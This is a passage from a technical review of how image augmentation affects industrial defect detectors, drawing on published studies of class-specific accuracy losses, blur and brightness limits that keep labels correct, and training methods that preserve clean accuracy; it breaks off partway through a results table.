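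*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports that cropping lowered accuracy in 12.3% of ImageNet classes on average. "Cassette player" lost accuracy in all 25 pairs of training runs, by an average of 22 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a drop of that size means 11 more errors, but chance is unlikely to explain all such losses. In a separate comparison, a statistical test at 99% confidence rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped for 2.6% of classes, and chance alone should produce no more than about 1%.

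One cause is that the same crop can preserve the evidence for one class and remove it for another. When Balestriero and colleagues tested six trained networks on cropped images, some classes were still recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. A crop keeps its label even when the evidence for that label is gone, so a network that fits such crops learns a false association between the label and what remains.

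Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found even larger differences on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when cropping reduced the height and width of the training images by 36%. Accuracy on coats fell from 86% at a 10% reduction to close to zero at 43%, so no single setting suited both classes.

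The effect of cropping also depends on the type of network. Balestriero and colleagues found, at 95% confidence, that cropping failed to help 4.5% of classes for ResNet-50, 1.0% for a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches) and 0.1% for a small ConvNeXt.

Other training settings can also lower accuracy in some classes. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small without changing the images, did not help 30.3% of classes for ResNet-50. A supplier that changes its training settings can therefore shift errors from one class to another, even with the same augmentation.

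Accuracy losses in particular classes can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, froze them, and added a simple classifier for plant and animal species. Stronger cropping during the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. Detectors such as PatchCore rely on frozen pretrained networks, so augmentation that someone else chose might make them worse at finding certain defects. The experiment didn't test defects, but a factory can check by trying two pretrained networks and comparing how many defects of each type are missed.

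### Ambiguous labels, and the case of the car and the wheel

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that many of these losses came from ambiguous or overlapping labels rather than real errors. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although some pictures show several objects and some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A change in augmentation can make a network predict one of these labels more often than the other, which lowers the score for one class even though the answers are still reasonable.

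ResNet-50 networks were scored again with corrected labels, which allow more than one right answer per picture. Each class's loss was measured as the gap between its best accuracy at any cropping strength and its accuracy at the strongest. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points, but with the corrected ones only 37 did, and none lost more than 11. Under the corrected labels, strong cropping gave the best result for barn spiders, the class with the alarming drop.

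A factory should make the same check before it blames augmentation for a rise in misses. If inspectors disagree about whether a faint mark is a scratch, some of the new "misses" may be borderline parts that a second inspector would pass. Two inspectors can re-examine the disputed parts without knowing what either model decided.

The remaining losses were real, and Kirichenko and colleagues traced them to augmented images of one class that resemble another class. In their example, a strong crop of a car picture may show only one wheel but keep the label "car". After many such crops, the network learns to answer "car" for a picture of a wheel. Accuracy on the class "wheel" then falls, even though nothing is wrong with the wheel images.

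In the most affected classes, about 53% of confusions involved similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and its cap, and 16% involved classes with nearly the same meaning. The other 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow. RandAugment and random colour changes produced the same kinds of confusion, often between classes that differ mainly in colour or texture. These augmentations could therefore be risky for surface inspection, where colour and texture may be the only differences between good and defective parts.

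Balestriero and colleagues tried to stop cropping only the classes that suffer, but it didn't work, and when Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment, it made matters much worse. In the car example, this fails because the network still receives crops of wheels labelled "car", while the wheel class has lost its own varied examples. The remedy is to weaken the cropping of cars instead.

To find the classes in the car's role, Kirichenko and colleagues looked for those to which the network wrongly assigned images more often as cropping grew stronger. For each one, they chose the cropping strength that gave the fewest errors, counting both images of the class that the network failed to recognise and images of other classes that it wrongly assigned to the class.

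| Cropping | All 1,000 classes | 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| None for the classes that suffer | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The adjustment raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.4 points (rounded to 2.5 in the paper) and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. With a small vision transformer, adjusting ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.28% to 55.49%. These gains may be slightly overstated because the same validation images were used both to choose the adjustments and to measure the result. Mild cropping for every class helped the affected classes more but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points, which may be acceptable if the affected classes are the ones that matter.

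### Applying this to good and defective parts

With only two classes, altered images of either class can look like the other. If misses rise after augmentation, engineers should look first at the altered images of *good* parts. An artificial shadow may look like a scratch, and because the image is labeled "good", the model learns to pass scratched parts. If false rejects rise, the altered images of *defective* parts are the more likely cause. For instance, a crop may leave out the dent and teach the model that clean metal is defective.

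Treating the two classes differently is riskier here than on ImageNet. If the software darkens only images of good parts, darkness becomes a sign of a good part, and the model may pass defective parts when the lamps dim. It is safer to weaken or remove the harmful alteration for both classes.

An augmentation can also harm a type of robustness it wasn't meant to affect. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) cites a finding by Idrissi and colleagues that random colour changes make models more robust to variation in brightness and colour but less robust to variation in an object's pose. A plant that adds colour changes to handle variation in its lighting should therefore repeat its test for a moved camera.

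Another approach is to leave the augmentation alone and give more weight to the classes that do badly. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, treat training as a game between two players. One player sets a weight for each class, and the other adjusts the network to maximise its weighted accuracy. Their method builds on a standard rule for updating the weights:

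$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{-\tau v_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\tau v_j}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the accuracy on class $i$, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose the weights start equal, $\tau = 5$, and accuracy is 98% on good parts and 90% on defective parts. The weights then become 0.40 for good parts and 0.60 for defective parts, so training emphasizes the defective parts more.

Putting all the weight on the worst class made training unstable, because a different class became the worst each time. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep every weight above zero. They report more even accuracy across classes on six datasets, with little change in the average. A factory could give each type of defect its own weight, but the method depends on measuring accuracy for each type, which is hard with only a few photographs of each.

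Before choosing a remedy, engineers can find the augmentation strength at which accuracy begins to fall for each type of defect. Angelakis and Rass propose training a few models at each of several widely spaced strengths, plotting the accuracy of every class, and adding finer steps only where a curve bends. They needed 112 models instead of 1,860. A plant with one main augmentation might need only 20 models, from four training runs at each of five strengths, to plot false rejects and the misses for each type of defect.

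## Checking that augmentation does not hide or imitate defects

Augmentation usually keeps an image's original label, so the label must still be correct after the image is altered. A blurred or cropped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. But a scratch on a cap may cover only a few dozen pixels, and an alteration that removes it makes the cap look good while the label still says "defective". Other alterations add something that looks like a scratch to an image labelled "good". Engineers can catch many of these false labels by examining the altered images before training.

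### How an alteration makes a label false

Surface defects give a model little visual information. Many are just a break in an edge, a thin line or a local bend on a plain or repetitive background, according to *Rough Path Signature-Guided Geometry Augmentation for Few-Shot Industrial Surface Defect Detection* (2026).

Blur can wipe out such a mark quickly. Suppose a scratch is 2 pixels wide and 8 grey levels darker than the metal. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$. For a long, straight mark of width $w$, the share of its depth that remains at the centre is:

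$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $w = 2$ and $\sigma = 3$, 26% of the weight falls on the scratch and the rest on clean metal, so the scratch keeps 26% of its depth, or about 2 grey levels.

| Width of the mark | $\sigma$ = 1 pixel | $\sigma$ = 3 pixels | $\sigma$ = 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 68% | 26% | 16% |
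| 5 pixels | 99% | 60% | 38% |
| 20 pixels | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The narrowest defect the plant must catch therefore determines how much blur is safe. To keep at least half of a mark's depth, $\sigma$ must be no more than about 0.74 times the mark's width, or 1.5 pixels for this scratch.

Image size also matters, because many models receive shrunken images. If the software shrinks the photograph to a quarter of its width and then blurs it with $\sigma = 3$, this has the same effect as blurring the original with $\sigma = 12$. The scratch then keeps 7% of its depth, or half a grey level.

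Brightness changes can also erase a scratch. If the metal has a brightness of 230 and the scratch 222, raising both by 15% takes them past 255, the highest value an ordinary image file can store, so both become pure white. Posterising, which here reduces the number of grey levels from 256 to 16, merges the scratch with the metal about half the time and doubles the brightness difference between them the other half, depending on where the boundaries between the new levels fall.

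Geometric changes can make a good part look like a reject. If a plant rejects labels tilted by more than two degrees, rotating a picture of a straight label by three degrees puts it over the limit.

Some research methods deliberately use such changes to create defects. *Automatic defect segmentation by unsupervised anomaly learning* (2022) copies a patch of a clean semiconductor image elsewhere in the same image and marks the pasted pixels as defective. In *Comparison of unsupervised image anomaly detection models for sheet metal glue lines*, Chen, Bandaru and colleagues (2025) made artificial defects for a Swedish car plant by bending the glue line in photographs of good glue lines with an image editor's warp tool. Yet Zuo, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *An Augmentation-based Model Re-adaptation Framework for Robust Image Segmentation*, list elastic deformation, a similar distortion, among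 the traditional augmentations. If a plant applied it to pictures of good glue lines and kept the label "good", the model would learn to pass wavy glue lines.

### Setting a limit for each operation

The formula for blur gives a starting point, but a scratch that is only 2 grey levels deep may still be detectable. If random noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, a single pixel reveals almost nothing, but the average of 100 pixels along the scratch has a noise of only 0.2. Inspectors can judge more directly whether a defect is still visible. One workable procedure is:

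1. The engineers collect 60 photographs of the mildest defects that the plant must reject and 60 of good parts that only just pass. The defects should include every type.
2. They apply one operation at five strengths and save the results at the size the model receives.
3. Two inspectors judge the images separately, without knowing the original labels. They start with the strongest alterations, because someone who has already seen a scratch clearly knows where to look for it.
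4. The inspectors then judge the unaltered photographs in the same way, which shows how often they disagree with the label even without augmentation.
5. The engineers set the limit at the strongest setting that leaves the verdicts on both groups practically unchanged.

With six operations, each inspector judges about 3,700 images, which takes around five hours at five seconds each. If they recognise all 60 defects at a given setting, the plant can be 95% confident that the setting hides fewer than about 5% of such defects. A rarer or more dangerous defect type needs its own set of photographs.

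Limits set separately for each operation can be too loose when the software combines them. Blur with $\sigma = 1$ leaves 5.5 of the scratch's 8 grey levels, and darkening the image to 60% of its brightness reduces that to 3.3. A final check is to generate a few hundred images with the complete augmentation program and have the inspectors judge those too.

Inspectors are an imperfect standard because they can overlook differences that a camera records. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes defects on the cans in MVTec AD 2 that are barely visible to people. For defects like these, the engineers can measure the contrast between the mark and its surroundings before and after altering the image.

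Sometimes the survey will show that real capture changes exceed the limit. If the lens can drift out of focus enough to blur images by $\sigma = 3$, but thin scratches disappear at 1.5, stronger augmentation won't help. The blurred images of scratched and good caps look alike, so training on them under either label would cause errors. The plant has to keep the lens in focus or stop inspecting when it isn't.

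Generated defect images need a similar check. *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) explains their appeal: geometric changes only show existing defects from new viewpoints and cannot produce new ones. But a generator may not produce the requested defect, so the paper calls for explicit quality control of the labels.

Efe and Temizel prompted an AI image editor to add a defect to each of 1,778 photographs of good products, for example by removing a nut from a bag of screws. People then reviewed the results with the help of an AI model and kept 1,463 for the training set, including only 258 of the 360 images of bags of screws. Some subtle defects, such as a nut smaller than the standard size, had too few valid images left, so Efe and Temizel dropped those types.

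### When the training set contains only good parts

A normal-only detector has no defect labels to falsify, but altered pictures of good parts can still lead it to accept defects as normal.

PatchCore's scoring rule shows why. With $p$ for the patches of an image $x$ and $m$ for those in the store $M$, the score is:

$$S(x)=\max_{p\in x}\;\min_{m\in M}\;\lVert p-m\rVert$$

Adding patches to $M$ can bring the nearest one closer but can never push it further away, so no image's score can rise. With an unchanged threshold, augmentation can therefore only reduce false rejects and only increase misses. (This is approximate in practice, because PatchCore keeps a sample of the patches rather than all of them.)

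Suppose the detector rejects any cap that scores above 4. A good cap in dim light scores 5 and a scratched cap scores 6, so the detector rejects both. After the engineers add slightly darkened copies of good-cap images to the training data, the dim cap's score falls to 2 and the scratched cap's to 5, so the detector passes the good cap and still rejects the scratched one. If they also add copies with artificial shadows, some of which look like scratches, the scratched cap's score may fall to 3, and the detector will pass it.

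A few photographs of real defects are enough for a basic check. Engineers can compare how much each operation lowers the scores of good parts under the changed conditions with how much it lowers the scores of defects. An operation that lowers both equally has no advantage over raising the threshold.

*What Makes a Good Data Augmentation for Few-Shot Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection?* (2023) excludes noise and image mixing because they could make good images look more like defective ones. It compares six other operations (rotation, mirroring, shrinking, shifting, colour changes and perspective changes) on 11 detectors and three datasets, with one to eight good training images.

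No operation helped every detector, and the effect on a single detector varied by product. Rotation raised PatchCore's score on one dataset by 1.7 to 3.6 points at every number of images tested, but on another it lowered the score in three of four cases, by up to 8.3 points. The benefit also tended to shrink as the number of real photographs grew. On the third dataset, rotation raised RD4AD's score from 84.4 to 91.3 with one defect-free image, but only from 92.1 to 93.5 with eight.

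These results are for accuracy on the datasets' ordinary test images, not robustness. Based on them, a plant with hundreds of good photographs has little reason to expect augmentation to improve a normal-only detector under ordinary conditions.

### A classifier trained on both good and defective images

If the training set also contains defects, the software can darken images of both good and defective parts, and the classifier can learn what a defect looks like in dim light. Efe and Temizel built such a classifier and compared it with detectors trained only on normal images and with related methods that score an image partly by its distance from good ones.

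The test used MVTec LOCO, a set of photographs of five products whose parts must follow rules. For example, each of the 15 compartments in a box must hold exactly one pushpin, and the fruit on a bottle's label must match the juice. The other products are breakfast boxes, bags of screws and cable connectors. The test included 575 good and 561 defective products, all real.

The training set had no real defects. A person described each product, and a language model proposed 20 ways to break the rules and wrote an editing instruction for each. The image editor then produced the defective pictures described above. The classifier learned to tell the good products from each type of rule violation. Its score for an image is the total probability it assigns to the defective classes:

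$$S(x)=1-\sum_{k\in G} p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$, and $G$ is the set of good classes. A product with several correct versions, such as juices of different fruits, has several good classes. Using several good classes added about 2 points of AUROC on unaltered images.

The test had seven capture conditions. One left the image unaltered, three reduced its brightness by 20%, 40% or 60%, and three shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15%, with the edge pixels repeated to fill the border. Efe and Temizel chose these changes so that the labels would stay correct. They avoided brightening images because bright areas could turn white and hide parts, and they avoided zooming in because that could cut parts off.

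Mixing the conditions at random simulates a production line that uses a fixed threshold under varying conditions. The figures for the mixture are averages over 100 random assignments.

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, each changed condition scored alone | AUROC, all conditions mixed | Lost separation | Shifted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
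| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| New classifier, full augmentation | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| New classifier, no test overlap | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The same change can affect two detectors very differently. Shrinking the pictures by 5% lowered CSAD's AUROC to 74.7%, about as much as removing 60% of the brightness did, while SALAD still scored 94.7%. Darkening the pictures by 40% lowered SALAD's score to 78.0%.

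### Lost separation and shifted scores

The last two columns of the table split each detector's loss in two, and each portion needs a different remedy. Suppose that in normal light every good part scores 1 and every defective part scores 3. If dim light raises these scores to 4 and 6, the detector still separates good from defective parts perfectly under either light, but a good part in dim light scores higher than a defective part in normal light. If half of the parts of each kind are in dim light, a quarter of the pairs of one good and one defective part are in the wrong order, and AUROC falls from 100% to 75%. This loss comes entirely from shifted scores, and it disappears if the plant uses a threshold of 2 in normal light and 5 in dim light.

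If dim light instead gives every part a score of 2, no threshold can separate the good parts from the defective ones.

Efe and Temizel calculate the two losses as:

$$\text{lost separation}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{alone}},\qquad \text{shifted scores}=A_{\text{alone}}-A_{\text{mixed}}$$

$A_{\text{alone}}$ is the average AUROC over the six changed conditions, each tested separately. The other two terms are the AUROC on unaltered images and on the mixture. The split slightly understates the shift because the mixture contains some unaltered images, which $A_{\text{alone}}$ excludes. Averaging over all seven conditions would give a shift of about 10 points for CSAD and 25 for SALAD.

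SALAD suffers mainly from shifted scores, so a plant using it could monitor the lighting and camera position and keep a separate threshold for each condition. That would avoid most of the loss but would not restore the original 96.4%, because SALAD's average AUROC within the changed conditions is 85.6%. CSAD mostly loses the separation between normal and defective scores, and separate thresholds would leave its AUROC at 75.0%. The practical remedy for CSAD is to keep the capture conditions close to those in the training images.

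With a single threshold, shifted scores would cause many false rejects. At the strongest settings, CSAD and SALAD scored most good products higher than half of the unaltered defective ones, while the new classifier scored almost no good products that high.

Efe and Temizel suggest that the classifier is more robust because it compares evidence for good and defective classes, and it learned both from images taken under the same conditions. A detector that measures distance from good images may produce a higher score after any change in appearance. Their experiment does not prove this explanation.

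The experiment also gives only limited evidence about augmentation, because Efe and Temizel used the published versions of the other detectors without retraining them. It therefore does not show what augmentation would have done for CSAD or SALAD. The direct evidence is the 1.7-point gain on unaltered images between the classifier's two versions.

That gain is an average over five products, and for one of them, the bags of screws, the full recipe lowered AUROC from 91.3% to 90.1% on unaltered images and from 90.1% to 87.7% on the mixture. One possible reason is that a screw of the wrong length counts as a defect, and shrinking the picture changes how long every screw looks. The model could correct for this by comparing the screw with the rest of the bag, but it may not have learned to. Each version was trained only once, so chance could also explain the difference.

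A plant with tightly controlled lighting and camera position might do better with one of the older detectors. On unaltered images, the full classifier scores 1.5 points below SALAD and 2.8 below CSAD. The version without test overlap scores 3.2 points below SALAD and 4.5 below CSAD.

The evidence covers one benchmark and two types of simulated change. Efe and Temizel excluded scratches and other surface damage from the test. Their recipe includes posterising to 16 grey levels and blurring with $\sigma$ up to 5 pixels on images 448 pixels wide. A missing pushpin remains obvious after either operation, but a faint scratch may not, so a plant that inspects surfaces should not copy these settings.

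### Printed codes, glue lines and contest entries

Augmentation works well when the object is large and the alteration doesn't change its meaning. Zuo and colleagues, working with Procter & Gamble, trained networks to find and cut out the anti-counterfeit codes printed on products. They trained on 1,370 early photographs and tested on 2,809 later ones, taken with different cameras and at different distances. Wide changes of scale are safe here because a code is still the same code at half its usual size.

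| Training alterations | Failed crops, FCN network | Failed crops, U-Net network |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, colour and small changes of scale (0.9 to 1.1) | 101 | 200 |
| The same, with large changes of scale (0.5 to 2) | 30 | 51 |
| Large changes of scale and stronger contrast changes | 8 | 20 |

These figures probably overstate the gain. Zuo and colleagues chose the new alterations partly by examining failures on the later photographs, which were also the test images. They also trained the networks further after each addition, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

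The glue-line study by Chen and colleagues had a much worse outcome. The plant's existing system was stopping production over good glue lines, mostly because of uneven lighting. They tested 17 types of detector trained only on normal images, using about 300 photographs per car part. They then repeated the experiment with random defocus, sensor noise, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%, each applied with 50% probability.

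| Detector | AUROC without the alterations | AUROC with the alterations |
|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 98.5 | 57.3 |
| SimpleNet | 98.3 | 86.9 |
| MMR | 98.0 | 82.4 |
| PatchCore | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| RD4AD | 94.3 | 57.2 |

Chen and colleagues describe the alterations as part of training but do not make clear whether they also altered the test images. If they altered only the training images, augmentation made the detectors perform badly on ordinary photographs. If they altered both, the result mainly shows that the detectors performed badly on altered images even after training on them. In either case, the defocus may have been too strong, since its radius of 3 to 10 pixels is large for a thin line in a photograph 640 pixels wide.

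The detectors' image-level F1 scores are almost no guide to false rejects, which were the plant's original problem, though the researchers take some comfort from the scores staying above 0.9. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are defective with the share of defective images that the detector flags. One detector had an F1 of 0.943 with an AUROC of only 12%, far worse than chance. Flagging every image gives the same F1 when about 89% of the test images are defective.

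Entries to the 2025 and 2026 VAND challenges, inspection contests that use MVTec AD 2, can be compared under real lighting changes. The table shows their F1 scores for marking defective pixels. Zhang and colleagues describe no augmentation in their SuperAD entry. *RoBiS* (2025) changed the lighting in half of its training samples, and SuperADD, a successor to SuperAD, multiplied pixel values by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

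| Entry | F1, regular light | F1, mixed light | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperAD (2025) | 47.8 | 43.2 | 4.6 |
| RoBiS (2025) | 51.0 | 46.5 | 4.5 |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4 | 54.4 | 3.1 |

RoBiS lost almost as much as SuperAD despite its lighting augmentation. Its score on fabric fell from 87.5 to 73.4. SuperADD did better, but Roming and colleagues also introduced a newer pretrained network, overlapping image sections and a different way of choosing the stored patches. They did not report testing the brightness change alone, so its contribution is unknown.

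SuperADD's alteration also differs from a real change of lamp. Roming and colleagues apply the random factor after normalisation, which subtracts an average brightness of roughly 120 from every pixel. A factor of 0.8 therefore turns bright metal at 200 into 184 and a dark background at 20 into 40. On a camera with a linear response, dimming the light by a fifth would give 160 and 16. The alteration reduces contrast and brightens dark areas, so it imitates haze more than dim light.

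SuperADD still often misses very thin scratches on cans and sheet metal. In regular light, it scored lower than SuperAD on both products (11.6 against 17.3 on cans, 55.7 against 59.5 on sheet metal), although its average was almost ten points higher. The augmentation may not be the cause, because SuperADD also shrinks every image to 62.5% of its size, which makes a 2-pixel scratch 1.25 pixels wide. Retraining once without the brightness augmentation and once at full image size would show which change weakens the detection of thin scratches.

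## Training so that clean accuracy is kept

Alterations that keep every label correct can still lower clean accuracy if the network trains on them too heavily. Engineers can limit this drop by adjusting how strong the alterations are, what share of the images is altered, how training ends, and how the network handles clean and altered images. All four adjustments are available for supervised models, but with a detector like PatchCore, engineers can adjust only the strength and number of the altered copies.

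### How strong, and how many

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) introduces an augmentation method whose strength is easy to control. It uses three kinds of random alteration: a filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, a smooth distortion that bends the picture, and a remapping of colours. As in AugMix, it applies these in random chains and averages the results with the original.

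For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, the colour remapping is:

$$\gamma(x) = x + \sum_{n=0}^{K}\beta_n \sin(\pi n x), \qquad \beta_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The strength is set by $\sigma$, and $\sigma = 0$ leaves the image unchanged. Terms with a large $n$ can shift nearly equal greys by very different amounts. When $n = 100$, a brightness of 0.500 does not change, but 0.505, little more than one grey level brighter, shifts by the full $\beta_n$, so smooth metal can come out speckled. This speckling probably explains why colour remapping alone raised accuracy on noisy ImageNet-100 pictures from 27.3% to 67.4%, although PRIME adds no noise. A plant that looks for fine surface marks should check this alteration especially carefully.

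| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust | PRIME, clean | PRIME, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 94.2 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7 | 51.9 | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | 88.0 | 49.7 | 85.9 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 38.1 | 77.0 | 55.0 |

Robust accuracy rose by at least 15 points on every dataset, while clean accuracy rose on two and fell on two. The ordinary ImageNet model came from another group, so differences in training could account for the 0.9-point gain in clean accuracy on ImageNet.

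To find out how augmentation strength affects clean and robust accuracy, Modas and colleagues multiplied $\sigma$ by a factor and trained a new ResNet-18 for each value. They tried 100 factors from 0.001 to 100 on CIFAR-10 and 20 factors from 0.01 to 100 on ImageNet-100. As the factor rose from its lowest value, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. Robust accuracy peaked at a factor of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on ImageNet-100.

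Beyond the peak, both accuracies decline slightly, so a plant has no reason to go past it. Below the peak, the right strength depends on how much a miss on an ordinary day costs compared with a false reject on a dim one. The peak differed by a factor of five between these two tasks, so it has to be found again for each new one. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, adapted PRIME to judging how full a container is, a task with few photographs.

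The share of altered images seems to matter less for clean accuracy. In another experiment, Modas and colleagues made a fixed number of altered copies of each image before training and kept the total number of training steps the same. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed at about 87% whether they added one copy or ten. Robust accuracy was 65% with one copy, 67.2% with four, and 68.8% when the program made new alterations on every pass. With one copy, half the training images were altered, and robust accuracy rose over ordinary training by about four-fifths as much as it did with new alterations on every pass.

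Fixed copies also let factory inspectors look through the exact images the model will train on. Training with new alterations on every pass took 1.27 times as long as ordinary training.

### How long to train, and what to finish on

A network trained on altered images until the end has no chance to adjust to the images it will receive in service. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) switched off strong augmentation for the last part of training. They kept random cropping and mirroring and used a low learning rate, so each step changed the weights only a little. The table shows clean accuracy with AutoAugment.

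| Network and dataset | Passes with AutoAugment | Before the ordinary finish | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 400 | 79.33 | 80.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 78.16 | 80.38 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 83.73 | 84.06 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 400 | 83.85 | 85.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 300 | 77.83 | 77.98 |

Longer training with augmentation helped reliably only with the ordinary finish, although it is often recommended because the network has more to learn. Going from 400 to 1,000 passes lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by more than a point without the finish and raised it by 0.3 points with the finish. The gain on ImageNet is small enough to be chance. The finish adds a modest amount of training, 50 or 200 passes on CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet.

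He and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, and the final round on ordinary images may undo some of the robustness. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, trained a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary images and the repainted ones discussed earlier. It reached 74.59% clean accuracy, against 76.13% with ordinary images alone, and a final round on ordinary images raised this to 76.72%. But the leaderboard's corruption error of 69.3% was measured before that round, so a supplier who quotes it alongside the 76.72% is combining results from two different versions of the network.

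Finishing training on ordinary images can recover most of the clean accuracy lost by training on very heavily altered ones. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained EfficientNet networks only on attacked ImageNet images. The B3 network reached 78.2% clean accuracy, and finishing on ordinary images raised this to about 81.5%, close to the 81.7% from ordinary training. After the same finish, the much larger B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above ordinary training. Xie and colleagues suspected that the finish partly overwrote what the networks had learned from the attacked images, so they looked for a way to train on both kinds at once. A plant that tries this finish should save the model beforehand and test both versions on altered and ordinary images.

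### Separate normalisation for altered images

Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network on a common scale. For each internal feature $z$, it subtracts the average $\mu$ over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Once deployed, the network uses averages stored during training. Suppose a feature averages 10 on ordinary images and 4 on darkened ones. If every training batch is half ordinary and half darkened images, the stored average is 7, which is wrong for both kinds of image.

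Xie and colleagues' method, AdvProp, keeps one set of these statistics for ordinary images and another for attacked ones, while sharing all other weights. After training, the engineers discard the second set. The finished model is as fast as before, and it can be used without checking whether an image is altered.

| EfficientNet-B7 training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 59.4 |
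| Attacked and ordinary images, shared statistics | 85.1 | 56.0 |
| AdvProp | 85.2 | 52.9 |

For this large network, separate statistics made little difference to clean accuracy but improved robustness. For a ResNet-50 with a baseline clean accuracy of 76.7%, shared statistics lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses separate statistics, raised it by 0.4 points. Small networks did better with weaker attacks. The smallest EfficientNet reached 77.6% with the weakest attack and 77.1% with the strongest.

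AdvProp needs much more computation than normal training because it computes an attack for every image. The strongest attack in these tests takes five steps, each about as much work as a normal training step. The network then trains on both the original and the attacked image, which brings the total to roughly seven times the work of normal training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting the number of passes to match the computation of normal training severely lowered accuracy.

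Ordinary augmentation avoids the computation needed to generate attacks, but the gains are smaller. When Xie and colleagues also used separate batch normalisation statistics for images altered by AutoAugment, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 points for the smallest network and did not change for the largest. Separate statistics are therefore worth trying mainly when a small network has lost clean accuracy. The method also needs batch normalisation, which vision transformers usually lack.

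A method that needs less computation is to retrain only the scale and offset that follow each normalisation step in a trained network. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that doing this on corrupted images improved robustness considerably, which suggests that the network had already learned robust features but gave them little weight. The training images had the same kind of corruption as the test images, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar changes.

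### Asking for the same answer on both versions

In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix's penalty for disagreement raised both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet-100. With PRIME's stronger alterations, the same penalty raised robust accuracy from 68.8% to 71.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.1% to 85.9%.

One plausible reason is that a network can only give the same answer for two versions of an image by ignoring whatever differs between them. If the alteration weakens a faint scratch, the penalty pushes the network to rely less on scratches. A plant should therefore add the penalty only after it has settled on how strong the alterations should be, and compare how many defects the network misses on ordinary images with and without it.

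The comparison can take place inside the network instead of at its final answer. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, start with two copies of a pretrained vision transformer. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and receives the clean image. The other, the student, receives a distorted version and learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features:

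$$L = L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{patch}} + 50\,L_{\text{attention}}$$

The three terms measure how much the student differs from the teacher in its summary of the whole image, its description of each patch, and the weight it gives each patch. The training needs no labels, so a factory could use its large supply of unlabelled photographs.

After a further round of training with labels, the student beat a model fine-tuned directly on distorted images in most of the tests. The distortions were extreme, such as deleting 75% or 90% of the pixels, and each student was trained and tested on one distortion at one strength. The method suits a camera that always takes poor pictures better than one that usually takes good ones. To protect clean accuracy, a plant would have to train the student on clean images too.

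### Refining the network's first layer

Suppress and Diversify (Yang et al., 2026) changes the network's filters rather than its training images. Early in training, it compares the first layer's filter outputs on ordinary images and corrupted copies, and saves the set of filters whose output is most stable. It then keeps the more stable half of that set and replaces the other half with shuffled and flipped copies. Training then continues as usual.

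The table shows results for a ResNet-50 without and with this step. The "unfamiliar" corruptions are again those of Mintun, Kirillov and Xie.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | Error on unfamiliar corruptions |
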